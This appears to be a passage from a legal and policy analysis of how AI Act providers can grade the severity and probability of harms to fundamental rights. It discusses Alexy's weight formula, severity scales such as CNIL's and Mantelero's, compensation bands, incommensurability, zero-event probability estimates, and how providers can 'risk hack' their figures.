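| Doubtful about the interference | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.5: the benefit prevails |
| Doubtful on both sides | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 | 2: the right prevails |

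Reliability measures confidence in the premises, not how often harm occurs. Engineers may mistake it for the probability of harm because the formula multiplies it by seriousness. Suppose a provider has tested its system on millions of applications and knows that it wrongly rejects 1 woman in 1,000. The harm is rare, but the premise is certain, so R₁ is 1. If the provider entered 1/1,000 instead, the right would score 0.004 against a benefit of 2, and it would almost never prevail.

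Even when read correctly, the formula can benefit a provider that has hardly tested its system. The provider can say that the claim that its system discriminates is merely "not evidently false", and so divide the weight of the right by four. Alexy holds that the more serious an interference is, the more certain the premises supporting it must be. This should count against such a provider, but the arithmetic in the second row of the table favours it. Anyone who uses the formula for AI would need a rule that doubt arising from a failure to test doesn't reduce the weight of the right.

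### Is balancing compatible with rights?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to balancing in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), before Alexy published the formula. He argued that when judges weigh a right against public goals, the right becomes just another goal, and the "fire wall" protecting individuals collapses. He also thought the weighing has no rational standards, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit.

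Alexy replied with a case from Germany's Constitutional Court. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with freedom of expression. It overturned the damages for "born murderer", which was part of a running joke that described other people in similar terms and was at most a moderate attack on him. It upheld the damages for "cripple", which it considered a serious humiliation. Alexy argues that these judgements are not arbitrary, because reasons can be given for them. He thinks that rights become harder to outweigh as an interference becomes more serious, which is why his scale doubles at each step. If the general weights are equal and the premises are certain, no light or moderate benefit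 can outweigh a serious interference.

The example is persuasive because most people can see why one insult was worse than the other, but it doesn't show that judges would agree in less obvious cases. The fire wall still has a gap, because a moderate benefit can outweigh a serious interference when the premises behind the interference are doubtful.

In *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), the Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that there is no common scale for weighing, say, privacy against public safety, and that the appearance of measurement lets judges avoid the moral argument they should be having. Balancing can also give weight to preferences that rights exist to exclude, such as a majority's dislike of a minority.

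Alexy responds to the problem of a common scale by arguing that judges compare the constitutional importance of privacy and safety in the case before them, rather than privacy and safety directly. The numbers only summarise these judgements, which the judges must still argue for. The test of legitimate aim can also exclude some prejudiced preferences before any weighing begins, but only if judges recognise them as prejudiced.

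This is a reasonable defence of courts, but anyone who makes it accepts much of what Tsakyrakis says about measurement. A provider that scores an interference as 2 and a benefit as 4 has only recorded its opinion. A court has to hear both sides and publish its reasons, whereas a provider following Article 9 of the AI Act can choose whom to consult and keep its file private. The provider therefore has much more freedom to choose the scores that suit it.

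### What balancing cannot justify

As the EDPS notes, nobody may weigh an absolute right, such as the prohibition of torture, against other interests. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent passengers on board. Shooting down the plane could save many people on the ground, and the passengers would probably die anyway, but the court held that killing them would treat them as mere objects and violate their human dignity.

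Qualified rights have a similar core, which the Charter calls their essence. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A court does not need to consider how useful a measure is if it compromises the essence of a right.

Even absolute rights need a rule about risk. Governments often want to deport people to countries where they might face torture, and they can never be certain that it won't happen. The European Court of Human Rights forbids deportation if there are substantial grounds for believing that the person faces a "real risk" of torture or inhuman treatment. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), it refused to weigh this risk against the danger that the person posed to the public. A risk that isn't "real" doesn't prevent deportation,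 so the court accepts some probability of a terrible violation. But it doesn't let a government accept a higher probability in return for a greater benefit. The "real risk" test is a risk acceptability criterion for an absolute right, which undermines the claim that no such criterion can be legitimate.

Yeung and Bygrave also see a limited role for risk assessment. They propose that an organisation must not do anything that would clearly violate rights, such as selling home assistants that record everything their owners say to target advertisements. They would use risk assessment only for borderline cases, where it is uncertain whether a plan would violate anyone's rights. The more probable and severe the possible violation, the stricter the safeguards must be, and some plans may not be allowed at all.

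On this view, a provider that knows its system marks down mothers without good reason must first correct this, even if few mothers apply. But Yeung and Bygrave are mainly concerned with uncertainty about whether something is a violation. The recruitment provider in the earlier example took every technically feasible measure and still expected its system to mark down five women unfairly each year. Each of the five would certainly be wronged, and the only uncertainty is who they will be. If that is a clear violation, the provider can't sell the system, and by the same reasoning an employer could hardly use human recruiters. If it is an acceptable risk, the provider needs a reason why five is low enough, which the distinction between clear and borderline cases doesn't provide.

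## Can the severity of non-physical harms be graded?

To justify accepting five unfair rejections a year, a provider must first explain how bad each one is. Safety engineers sort injuries into categories such as "minor", "serious" and "fatal", and broadly agree on what belongs in each. Lawyers and regulators have drawn up similar categories for interferences with rights. These scales separate trivial interferences from grave ones fairly well. But they differ on what makes an interference grave, and a provider can't multiply their grades by a probability.

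### The scales in use

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) tell companies to judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people suffer it) and its irremediability (how hard it is to restore those people to their earlier position). The principles set no levels for any of the three. Companies mainly use these criteria to decide which harms to deal with first, and a rough ranking is enough for that, but a provider under the AI Act also has to decide which harms it may leave as they are.

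The French data protection authority, CNIL, sets severity levels in its 2018 guides to privacy impact assessment. The levels depend only on how hard people find it to overcome the consequences.

| Level | Consequences for the people affected |
|---|---|
| Negligible | A few inconveniences, which they overcome without any problem |
| Limited | Significant inconveniences, which they overcome despite a few difficulties |
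| Significant | Significant consequences, which they should overcome, but with serious difficulty |
| Maximum | Significant or even irreversible consequences, which they may not overcome |

The test is easy to understand, but assessors can apply it differently. CNIL's examples put losing a job at the third level, whereas the EU's 2017 guidelines on high residual risks use the wording of the fourth level to describe it. Whether an organisation has to consult the authority could therefore depend on which level the assessor chooses.

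The most detailed scale comes from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, which wrote a proposal for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, give points for three things and add them up:

- **Gravity** has four levels: catastrophic, critical, serious, and moderate or minor.
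- **The number of people affected** has four bands: up to 10,000, up to 100,000, up to 1 million, and more than 1 million.
- **Likelihood** is worth up to 4 points, while gravity and the number of people together are worth up to 6.

Mantelero criticises several features of this design. Each level of gravity comes with a fixed duration, so a catastrophic harm is always irreversible, a critical one enduring and a serious one temporary. But a serious harm can also be irreversible. A student whom a biased system keeps out of university may get in a year later, but will still have lost that year. The proposal justifies giving severity more points than likelihood by its priority in human rights work, but doesn't explain why the ratio should be 6 to 4.

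The Council of Europe's own method, HUDERIA, was less prescriptive. It grew out of the Turing Institute's proposal and was adopted by the Committee on Artificial Intelligence in November 2024, according to the Council of Europe. Its *HUDERIA* page lists scale, scope, probability and reversibility among the concepts the method builds on. The Committee of Ministers approved HUDERIA in February 2025 and an accompanying model, COBRA, a year later. Both are non-binding, and governments may adapt them or use only parts of them, so two countries that follow HUDERIA could grade the same harm differently.

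Some governments have built their own tools, such as Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions by public bodies, which produces a single score. Mantelero calculates that effects on rights can contribute at most 20 of the 126 points, while data management contributes 44. The tool adds 3 points if the people affected are particularly vulnerable and 4 if the system creates barriers for disabled people, with no explanation for the difference. If an agency earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the score falls by 15%, and Mantelero finds no evidence for either percentage.

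The Dutch interior ministry's tool uses three grades instead of points, based on how far an interference affects the core of a right. A serious interference needs a justification, a moderately serious one needs due diligence, and a less serious one carries no specific conditions. Mantelero objects that this leaves out probability. But the Dutch tool has one advantage over the Canadian one because each grade has a clear consequence, so an assessor knows what follows from choosing it.

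### Grading each right separately

Mantelero's method produces a separate result for each right. An assessor first grades the gravity of the harm as low, medium, high or very high, using case law and considering how vulnerable the affected people are. The assessor then grades the effort needed to overcome the harm and reverse its effects. A four-by-four matrix combines the two grades into a level of severity, and a second matrix combines severity with likelihood.

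The method doesn't combine the results for different rights because, legally, good treatment under one right can't compensate for bad treatment under another. For example, a bank can't excuse a discriminatory credit-scoring system by keeping applicants' data secure. A single score, like Canada's, could hide such a trade-off.

The scale has four levels because assessors who are unsure tend to choose the middle when the number of levels is odd. Mantelero also wants experts to adapt the matrix to each case and to record how they designed it. Adapting it makes the method flexible, but also lets a provider's experts design a matrix in which their product does well.

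Assessing effort separately improves on scales that assume grave harms last longest. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, which governs additions to the list of high-risk uses, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Mantelero considers this too rigid and gives the example of a classroom robot that uses discriminatory language, where a teacher who steps in at once may be able to undo most of the damage.

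Human rights and AI experts gave positive feedback on this combination of factors at workshops in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara. The feedback suggests that practitioners find it usable, but is not evidence that two of them would give the same harm the same grade.

### One case on two scales

In an invented case, a country's civil service uses a model to score video interviews. The model scores stammering as poor preparation and rejects all 4,000 applicants who stammer. The service corrects the fault within a year and invites them to apply again, but they have lost a year's pay and seniority.

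| | Turing Institute proposal | Mantelero's method |
|---|---|---|
| How grave is it? | "Serious", if the assessor treats the harm as temporary | High, because the system excludes people because of a disability |
| How hard is it to undo? | No separate grade | High, because applicants must start again and can't recover the lost year |
| How many people? | Lowest of four bands | Highest level, because it affects the whole group |
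| Where does the number count? | Severity | Likelihood |

The results differ most on the number of people affected. The proposal uses absolute numbers, so 4,000 people fall in the bottom band. Mantelero uses the share of the group at risk, and defends this with the example of a health system that discriminates against everyone with a rare disease. If only 5,000 people have the disease, the proposal gives the lowest score for number of people, even though the system harms all of them.

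The choice can also reverse a ranking. If a second fault in the civil service's model rejected 40,000 of the other 2 million applicants at random, with the same consequences for each, the proposal would put it in a higher band than the first fault. Under Mantelero's method, it would have a much lower exposure than the first, because it would affect only 2% of the people at risk.

A provider should report the percentage and the absolute number separately. The percentage doesn't show that the second fault harms ten times as many people, and the absolute number doesn't show that the first shuts an entire group out of a career. Combining the two figures would require deciding how many random rejections are as bad as excluding a whole group.

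### What makes an interference severe?

The existing scales mostly define severity with near-synonyms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude". Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, try to replace these with things an assessor can look for. They grade interferences with rights rather than violations, because a court either finds a violation or doesn't, while an interference can be slight or serious. For example, staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is worse, filming them in their living room through an open window is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is among the worst.

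Few people would dispute this order. The EU's Court of Justice also treats seriousness as a matter of degree. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that judges must measure how serious an interference with rights is to decide whether a public interest justifies it.

Malgieri and Santos divide their parameters into three groups: what the law indicates, how people perceive the interference, and how it changes people's lives. An assessor rates each parameter low, medium or high. The table lists some of the parameters, with the limits that Malgieri and Santos acknowledge.

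| Parameter | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The law's own ranking | The GDPR has higher maximum fines for breaking its basic principles than for poor record-keeping | Fines also reflect blame and deterrence, and many laws have no ranking |
| Duration | A platform leaves abusive posts up for months | Some serious violations are brief |
| Number of rules broken | An advertiser uses data on race without consent, breaking two EU laws | Several articles may impose the same duty |
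| Perception | People feel indignation or fear | It is hard to collect before anyone has used the system |
| Financial loss | A person loses income or an opportunity | The same loss is worse for someone with less money |
| Reversibility | A rejected applicant may or may not get another chance | It is hard to predict |
| Well-being | A person becomes depressed or loses standing in a community | The effects overlap and depend on culture |

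They leave out whether the organisation acted deliberately, which Yeung and Bygrave had suggested as a measure. Intent may justify a larger fine, but a woman who loses a job through accidental bias is no better off than one an employer excludes on purpose. Leaving out intent also suits a risk criterion, since providers rarely intend their systems to discriminate. But deliberate discrimination may be more insulting, in which case intent affects the harm itself.

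The list is more useful as a set of questions than as a scale. It has no rule for combining the ratings, and Malgieri and Santos say the result depends on a human assessment of all the circumstances. Duration, reversibility and the number of people each appear in two of the three groups, so an assessor could easily count them twice. The first group applies only when someone has broken a rule, so a lawful but very intrusive fraud check would score nothing on it, although the aim was to measure interferences, lawful or not.

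### Whose judgement of severity?

Malgieri and Santos include perceptions partly because the European Court of Human Rights does. Under its guidance on which cases to hear, the Court considers both how serious a violation seems to the applicant and what is objectively at stake. They recommend consulting society at large, affected groups and individuals, since experts can present political choices as technical ones.

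Surveys suggest that how severe a non-physical harm seems depends on whom one asks. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but people in different countries disagreed significantly about which content was worse. The exponential rise suggests that a four-point scale with equal steps would understate how much worse the top category is. The disagreement is a bigger problem for a provider that sells one system in many countries, because a single grade can't match what people think in all of them.

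People's experience also affects their judgements. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about social media comments. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and those who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to label a comment toxic. Labelling a comment toxic isn't the same as rating a harm's severity, but the result suggests that a panel with few members of the affected group would underestimate some harms. Both studies concern online content, and the level of agreement may differ for harms such as a lost job or a refused loan.

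Perceptions can also be mistaken. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, which Malgieri and Santos cite, gives two examples. People may believe that a platform is suppressing their posts when the posts just weren't popular. They may also feel safe because a platform claims to anonymise their data, when flaws in the anonymisation let outsiders identify them. A scale based only on perception would record a harm in the first case and none in the second.

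*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* argues that seismologists succeeded in quantifying the size of earthquakes by excluding the values of people with an interest in the result. This would be a reason to leave perceptions out of severity grades. But an earthquake has a physical size that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Discrimination has no equivalent, so removing every value judgement would leave only counts of people, days and euros. An assessor can still keep these counts separate from the judgement of how much they matter, so that others can check the counts and dispute the judgement.

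### What courts pay

Courts regularly put a monetary value on non-physical harm, which is the best evidence that people can grade it in practice. In Britain, employment tribunals compensate victims of discrimination for "injury to feelings", separately from lost earnings. They use three compensation bands, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Vento* (2002) and the tribunals' presidents update every year. The following figures apply to claims made in the year from 6 April 2025.

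| Band | Typical case | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | A less serious case, such as a single incident | £1,200 to £12,100 |
| Middle | A serious case that doesn't merit the top band | £12,100 to £36,400 |
| Upper | The most serious cases, such as a long campaign of harassment | £36,400 to £60,700 |

The bands work because tribunals can compare each new case with earlier ones, and higher courts can correct an award that is out of line. A provider has no higher court to correct its grades. Even for courts, the bands leave much to judgement. The highest award in the lower band is about ten times the lowest. In *Vento*, the tribunal awarded a police officer £50,000 for injury to feelings and the Court of Appeal reduced this to £18,000, although both considered the same treatment.

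The European Court of Human Rights also awards money for non-financial damage, although it publishes no similar bands. *Measuring Violations of Human Rights* (Altwicker-Hämori, Altwicker and Peters, 2016) analyses these awards statistically. Malgieri and Santos draw on this work for three elements of gravity: a violation's intensity, consequences and duration. The court also considers economic conditions in the country concerned, so the same violation can lead to different awards in two countries. The sums are therefore a poor measure of severity unless they are adjusted for this.

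*Bindl v Commission* (2025), decided by the EU's General Court, is at the other end of the scale. A German man had used a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a European Commission website, which unlawfully sent his IP address to the United States. The court ordered the Commission to pay him €400 for leaving him uncertain about what was happening to his data. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses the case to show that courts can put a price on an interference with data protection. But he had asked for €400, so the judgment doesn't show what the court would have awarded on a larger claim.

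Compensation awards leave out much non-physical harm. Awards for injury to feelings depend on what the person felt, so an applicant who never learns that a system marked her down because of her sex receives nothing. The draft European standard would still count this as harm. Courts also value harm to individual claimants, and nobody can claim for the general loss when thousands of people stop expressing their opinions because they think software is monitoring them. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that it couldn't quantify effects on fundamental rights in money.

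Compensation also does not always reflect how serious a breach is. Malgieri and Santos note that under the GDPR, someone can't claim more merely because one use of their data broke several rules. Claims don't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, and a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can be enough. In *Scalable Capital* (2024), the Court of Justice held that physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-physical damage. This counts against engineering scales that put every injury above every loss of privacy.

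Awards could still help a provider check its grades. If it rated a single insulting message above a year of harassment, it could see from the *Vento* bands that tribunals rank them the other way round. But the provider shouldn't treat awards as prices. If a system exposed 10,000 people to uncertainty like Mr Bindl's, compensation at €400 each could come to €4 million, but being able to afford that wouldn't make the interference acceptable.

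### Can different rights be compared?

Deciding whether secret filming is worse than losing a job interview through discrimination is harder than ranking four ways of filming someone. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that fundamental rights can often hardly be compared or put on a common scale, and that many risks to them are hard to measure and add up. It adds that the meaning of each right depends on others. For example, people who lose their privacy may also become less willing to speak freely, so grading harms to privacy and free speech separately could miss part of the harm.

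The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's test for incommensurability, described in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), makes this objection precise. Suppose that neither a month of secret monitoring at work nor an unfairly lost interview seems worse than the other. If they were equally bad, shortening the monitoring by one day should make the lost interview the worse of the two. Yet most people would still be unable to say which is worse. The two harms therefore aren't equal, and neither is worse, so no number can represent how bad each of them is.

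Raz also thought that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them, so that someone who would give up a friend for the right price doesn't understand friendship. People who see equal treatment this way may object to asking how much privacy should be given up for it, whatever the answer.

The philosopher Ruth Chang replies by distinguishing incommensurability from incomparability. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a blog post on one of Chang's essays, explains that two items are incommensurable if no common scale can measure both, and incomparable only if no positive relation, such as "better than", holds between them. For example, judges at a talent show can agree that a superb singer is better than a clumsy juggler without having a unit for measuring talent.

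Chang uses extreme cases, where one wrong is clearly worse than another, to argue that harder comparisons are possible too. Counting the visitors to a shop is clearly a lesser wrong than refusing someone a job because of her race. The shop could make its counting slightly more intrusive, step by step, until it records every customer's face and movements. At some point it becomes hard to say which wrong is worse, but it would be odd if one tiny step made the two wrongs impossible to compare. Chang concludes that they remain comparable and are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

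The argument resembles the puzzle about when grains of sand become a heap, and critics suspect it exploits the same vagueness. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2023) nevertheless defends Chang's view that apples and oranges can be compared. Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* collects recent work on both sides of the debate.

A provider doesn't need to settle this dispute to use broad grades. Even if some pairs of harms are incomparable, many can be compared, and those are enough to separate the top of a scale from the bottom. But Raz's test counts against fine distinctions between different rights. If shortening the monitoring by a day doesn't help anyone choose, a scale with 100 levels would create false precision. For the same reason, "high" for privacy and "high" for discrimination should mean that neither is clearly worse,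 not that a provider can exchange one for the other.

Gasiola and colleagues propose building a ranking from decisions that society has already made. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it ranks the two interests in that case. With enough rulings, one could work out how courts weigh different factors. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses also reflects a ranking by legislators. Gasiola and colleagues cite several proposals for graded scales, including Alexy's and *Quantifying values* by Sass, Novelli and Zio (2026).

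Grading severity from court decisions would be less arbitrary than letting each provider invent a ranking. However, a court that rules for a company may have found the interference serious but the company's reasons stronger, so the ruling alone does not show how severe the interference was. Researchers would have to code what judges wrote about seriousness separately from who won.

### Why grades can't be multiplied

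Grades such as "low", "medium" and "high" are ordinal, like the severity scores in a risk matrix. They rank harms but can't show that one is twice as bad as another. Multiplying severity by a probability requires a cardinal scale with a true zero, such as the scales used to measure length.

Adding the scores, as the Turing Institute's proposal does, causes the same problem. The example below leaves out the number of people and scores likelihood from 1 to 4.

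| Risk | Gravity scored 1, 2, 3, 4 | Gravity scored 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, least likely | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Serious, most likely | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The serious harm is the larger risk with the first set of numbers, and the catastrophic harm is larger with the second. Both sets rank the four levels of gravity in the same order, so the scale gives no reason to prefer either result. Averages have the same problem.

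Mantelero avoids the arithmetic by using verbal labels instead of numbers. This is more honest, but somebody still has to decide whether "high" severity with "low" likelihood is a medium or a high risk. That decision involves the same trade-off as the arithmetic, but the matrix at least makes it visible.

Some risks can be compared without numerical scores. If one harm has a higher severity grade than another and is at least as likely, it is the greater risk under any scoring that keeps the grades in order. The comparison is difficult only when one harm is more severe and the other is more likely.

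Gasiola and colleagues are more optimistic because they think economists' rankings of preferences rest on underlying cardinal values. But economists often need only the ranking, and they need more information to work out how far apart the ranked outcomes are. One way to get it is to ask people to choose between gambles. If a job applicant thinks a certain loss of one interview is as bad as a 10% chance of being shut out of her profession, then being shut out is ten times as bad for her. Health researchers use similar questions to value illnesses.

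In principle, a provider could ask such questions of people like those its system will rank. It would then have cardinal values for each person, but these would vary between people, and the provider would have to decide how to combine them. Some people might also refuse to answer, for instance because they don't think any chance of a better outcome could make discrimination acceptable. Leaving them out would bias the results towards people who are willing to make the trade.

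## What does probability mean for these harms, and how should it be combined with severity?

Asking people to choose between gambles could at best give a provider the severity of each harm. The engineers' formula also requires a probability, which assumes that the harm may or may not happen. But some non-physical harms are certain to happen, and others are facts about a whole population.

### Chance events, certain interferences and unequal rates

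Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan and to monitor borrowers' accounts. The system sometimes refuses an applicant who would have repaid. A wrongful refusal is a chance event, like the failure of a clamp in an infusion pump. It happens to some applicants but not others, so a probability scale describes it well.

The system also reads every borrower's transactions every day, so the probability of interference is 1 for everyone who has a loan. It would still be 1 if the bank checked only the balance once a month, even though that would be much less intrusive. Both kinds of monitoring belong in the top probability row of any risk matrix, so the assessment depends on how serious the interference is and whether the bank can justify it.

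The system also wrongly refuses 6% of creditworthy women but only 2% of creditworthy men. This inequality is the gap between two probabilities, so it can be seen only across the whole population of applicants, not in a single refusal. The bank could close the gap by wrongly refusing 6% of creditworthy men too, but that would help no women and harm more men. A limit on the gap alone would allow this, and a 6% limit on each person's chance of wrongful refusal would allow the current inequality, so the bank needs both limits.

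Probability can also describe how uncertain the bank is about the gap. If the bank tested the system on only 100 creditworthy women and 100 creditworthy men, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 9 percentage points. "A 90% chance that the system is biased" would describe that uncertainty, not how often anything happens. Testing more people would narrow the range but would not make the system fairer.

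### The choice of event

Gasiola and colleagues point out that a forecast of a 40% chance of rain can give the probability of different events. It may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, that rain will fall for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain, or that it will definitely rain, but over only 40% of the area. The last meaning is closest to the bank's unequal error rates, where some harm is certain and the question is who it falls on.

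The same ambiguity affects AI systems. Suppose a chatbot causes one harm per million conversations and holds 100 million conversations a day, three with each user. If the harms fall on users at random, the provider could report any of these figures:

| What the provider reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that a given conversation causes harm | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that a given user suffers harm within a year | About 1 in 900 |
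| Chance that somebody suffers harm today | Practically 1 |
| Expected number of harms | 100 a day, or 36,500 a year |

In the matrix for the infusion pump, a serious harm with a probability of 1 in 1 million called for investigation, and one with a probability of 1 in 900 would be unacceptable. Real-world rates also depend on what is counted, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

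The yearly figure for each user is the most useful for judging how much risk one person bears from the system, and HSE uses this form for its limits on fatal risk. But it is still an average. If all the harms fell on the most vulnerable 1% of users, each of them would have about a 1 in 10 chance of harm every year, and everyone else would have none.

Large numbers of users also make rare harms hard to find in advance. A test of 1,000 conversations would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up a harm that occurs once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get around this by sampling many answers to each test question. A question that gets a harmless answer the first time may get a harmful one once in every 10,000 tries. If question *i* has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer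 to n questions is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of questions increases, so the researchers can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Much of their work concerns instructions for making dangerous substances, which a checker can recognise in a single answer. Discrimination is harder to forecast this way because it often shows up only when someone compares the answers different people get.

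### Harms that build up

Some harms build up over many interactions. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health very slightly. A provider could classify every post as low-risk even though the posts together do real damage.

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) discusses an extreme case of this, the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always moves up. At setting 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

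Norcross replies that some of the steps must make an objective difference even if the man can't feel it, since he isn't screaming at all at 0 and is screaming a lot at 1,000. The reply is convincing, but it wouldn't help a provider that tests one step at a time. If a companion chatbot makes its users a little more dependent with each message, testers who compare neighbouring messages may find nothing. They would have to compare users at the beginning and end of a year, and ideally also compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. OpenAI describes risk that becomes clear only over time as a long-term challenge, because the signs can be scattered across otherwise ordinary conversations.

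### Harms nobody reports, and the estimate of zero

Providers often learn about harm from complaints, but people can complain only about what they notice. Gasiola and colleagues observe that privacy harms, unlike injuries, don't always leave visible evidence. If 1 in 100 people harmed by the chatbot reports it, the provider will receive 365 reports a year instead of 36,500. The bank can see which borrowers fail to repay, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To measure wrongful refusals directly, it would have to lend to a sample of applicants the system rejected.

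For covert monitoring, the provider may know exactly how many people it exposes (P1) but not how many of them suffer as a result (P2). The draft European standard avoids having to estimate P2 by counting the monitoring itself as harm.

A frequentist equates probability with observed frequency, and so may assign a probability of 0 to a harm that has never occurred in the data. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this rewards a provider for collecting little data, because a harm with a probability of 0 counts as posing no risk.

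Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has not yet gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend using 3/n as the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for an event's probability after n cases without it, if n is above 30. This works because an event with a probability of 3/n has only about a 5% chance of never occurring in n cases. If the chatbot's provider tested 3,000 conversations and found no harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 harms a day. The provider would need 3 million harmless conversations to be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 1 million.

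A Bayesian starts from a prior, an initial judgement of how probable the event is, and adjusts it as data come in, so the estimate needn't be zero. But the choice of prior matters when data are scarce. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average estimates of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000 for the same 3,000 conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends a prior that includes whatever is already known, and warns that using the upper limit out of caution can have the opposite effect in later calculations. For example, a provider might keep an old model that causes harm in 1 in 2,000 conversations because the upper limit for its barely tested replacement is 1 in 1,000, even though the replacement could well be safer.

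### Combining probability with severity

The AI Act's definition of risk doesn't explain how to combine probability with severity. Gasiola and colleagues compare several methods. The most familiar is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

When severity and probability are combined into one score, an extremely severe but very improbable harm can get a low score. A regulator can avoid this with a severity-first approach, setting a severity threshold and investigating probability only for systems above it. A probability-first approach starts with a probability threshold instead.

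The table applies these methods to three possible harms from the bank's system, using invented scores and thresholds. An expected risk above 1.5 counts as high. The severity-first rule selects harms with a severity of at least 20, then drops any with a probability below 1 in 10,000. The probability-first rule selects harms with a probability of at least 1%, then drops any with a severity below 1.

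| Harm | Severity | Probability | Expected risk | Severity-first | Probability-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report to the police for fraud | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0: low | High | Low |
| Wrongful refusal of a loan | 50 | 4% | 2.0: high | High | High |
| Misleading message urging the customer to borrow more | 2 | 90% | 1.8: high | Low | High |

The results differ because each method applies a strict threshold to the first quantity and a lenient one to the second. Gasiola and colleagues say that the order matters, but the bank would select the same harms if it applied the same two thresholds in the opposite order.

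Assessing severity first has a practical advantage for harms to rights, because it doesn't require multiplying severity by probability. A provider that can grade severity only as "low", "medium" or "high" can still decide which grades need further investigation, and then what probability is unacceptable for each.

The remaining method, balancing, brings in benefits and costs. Gasiola and colleagues divide it into two steps. The first weighs the potential harm to rights against the system's purpose, which gives the risk without regulation. The second weighs how far regulation would reduce that risk against what it would cost providers, deployers and regulators. Legislators can then ban the system, regulate it or leave it unregulated, and they choose the lightest of these classifications that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.

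Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act works this way, citing its ban on systems that infer employees' emotions, which has an exception for medical and safety purposes. The exception shows that legislators considered a system's purpose when they chose what to ban. Lawyers still dispute whether Article 9 lets a provider do the same when judging a residual risk, and the exception doesn't settle that question.

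### Is the AI Act severity-first?

Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. They give three main reasons:

- Article 5(1)(h) bans the police, with some exceptions, from using live facial recognition in public places, however probable or improbable any harm is.
- The bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities do consider how likely significant harm is, but Gasiola and colleagues interpret this as a second step after assessing severity.
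- The Act's list of high-risk uses contains only uses that could have severe effects. A provider can then argue under Article 6(3) that its particular system poses no significant risk, for instance because interference is improbable.

The facial recognition ban is only weak evidence that the Act puts severity before probability, because an expected-risk approach could produce the same ban. Scanning the faces of everyone in a square is certain to interfere with their privacy, so the probability is 1 and multiplying severity by it changes nothing. The rules on manipulation don't specify an order either. The list of high-risk uses is better evidence, since legislators first picked out the serious uses and then let a low probability of harm lower the classification. But they used that order to decide which systems the Act regulates, and Article 9 doesn't require a provider to consider severity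 first when it judges a residual risk.

They also argue that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, although a very low probability might justify regulating the system instead of banning it. This fits the "real risk" test that the European Court of Human Rights applies to deportation.

### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk gives a provider the result it wants. The chatbot provider could do this without stating a false figure, by counting reported harms instead of all harms and dividing by conversations instead of users. With 365 reports from 36.5 billion conversations a year, it could truthfully state a rate of one reported harm per 100 million conversations. But each user would still have a 1 in 900 chance of harm every year, which is about 110,000 times as high.

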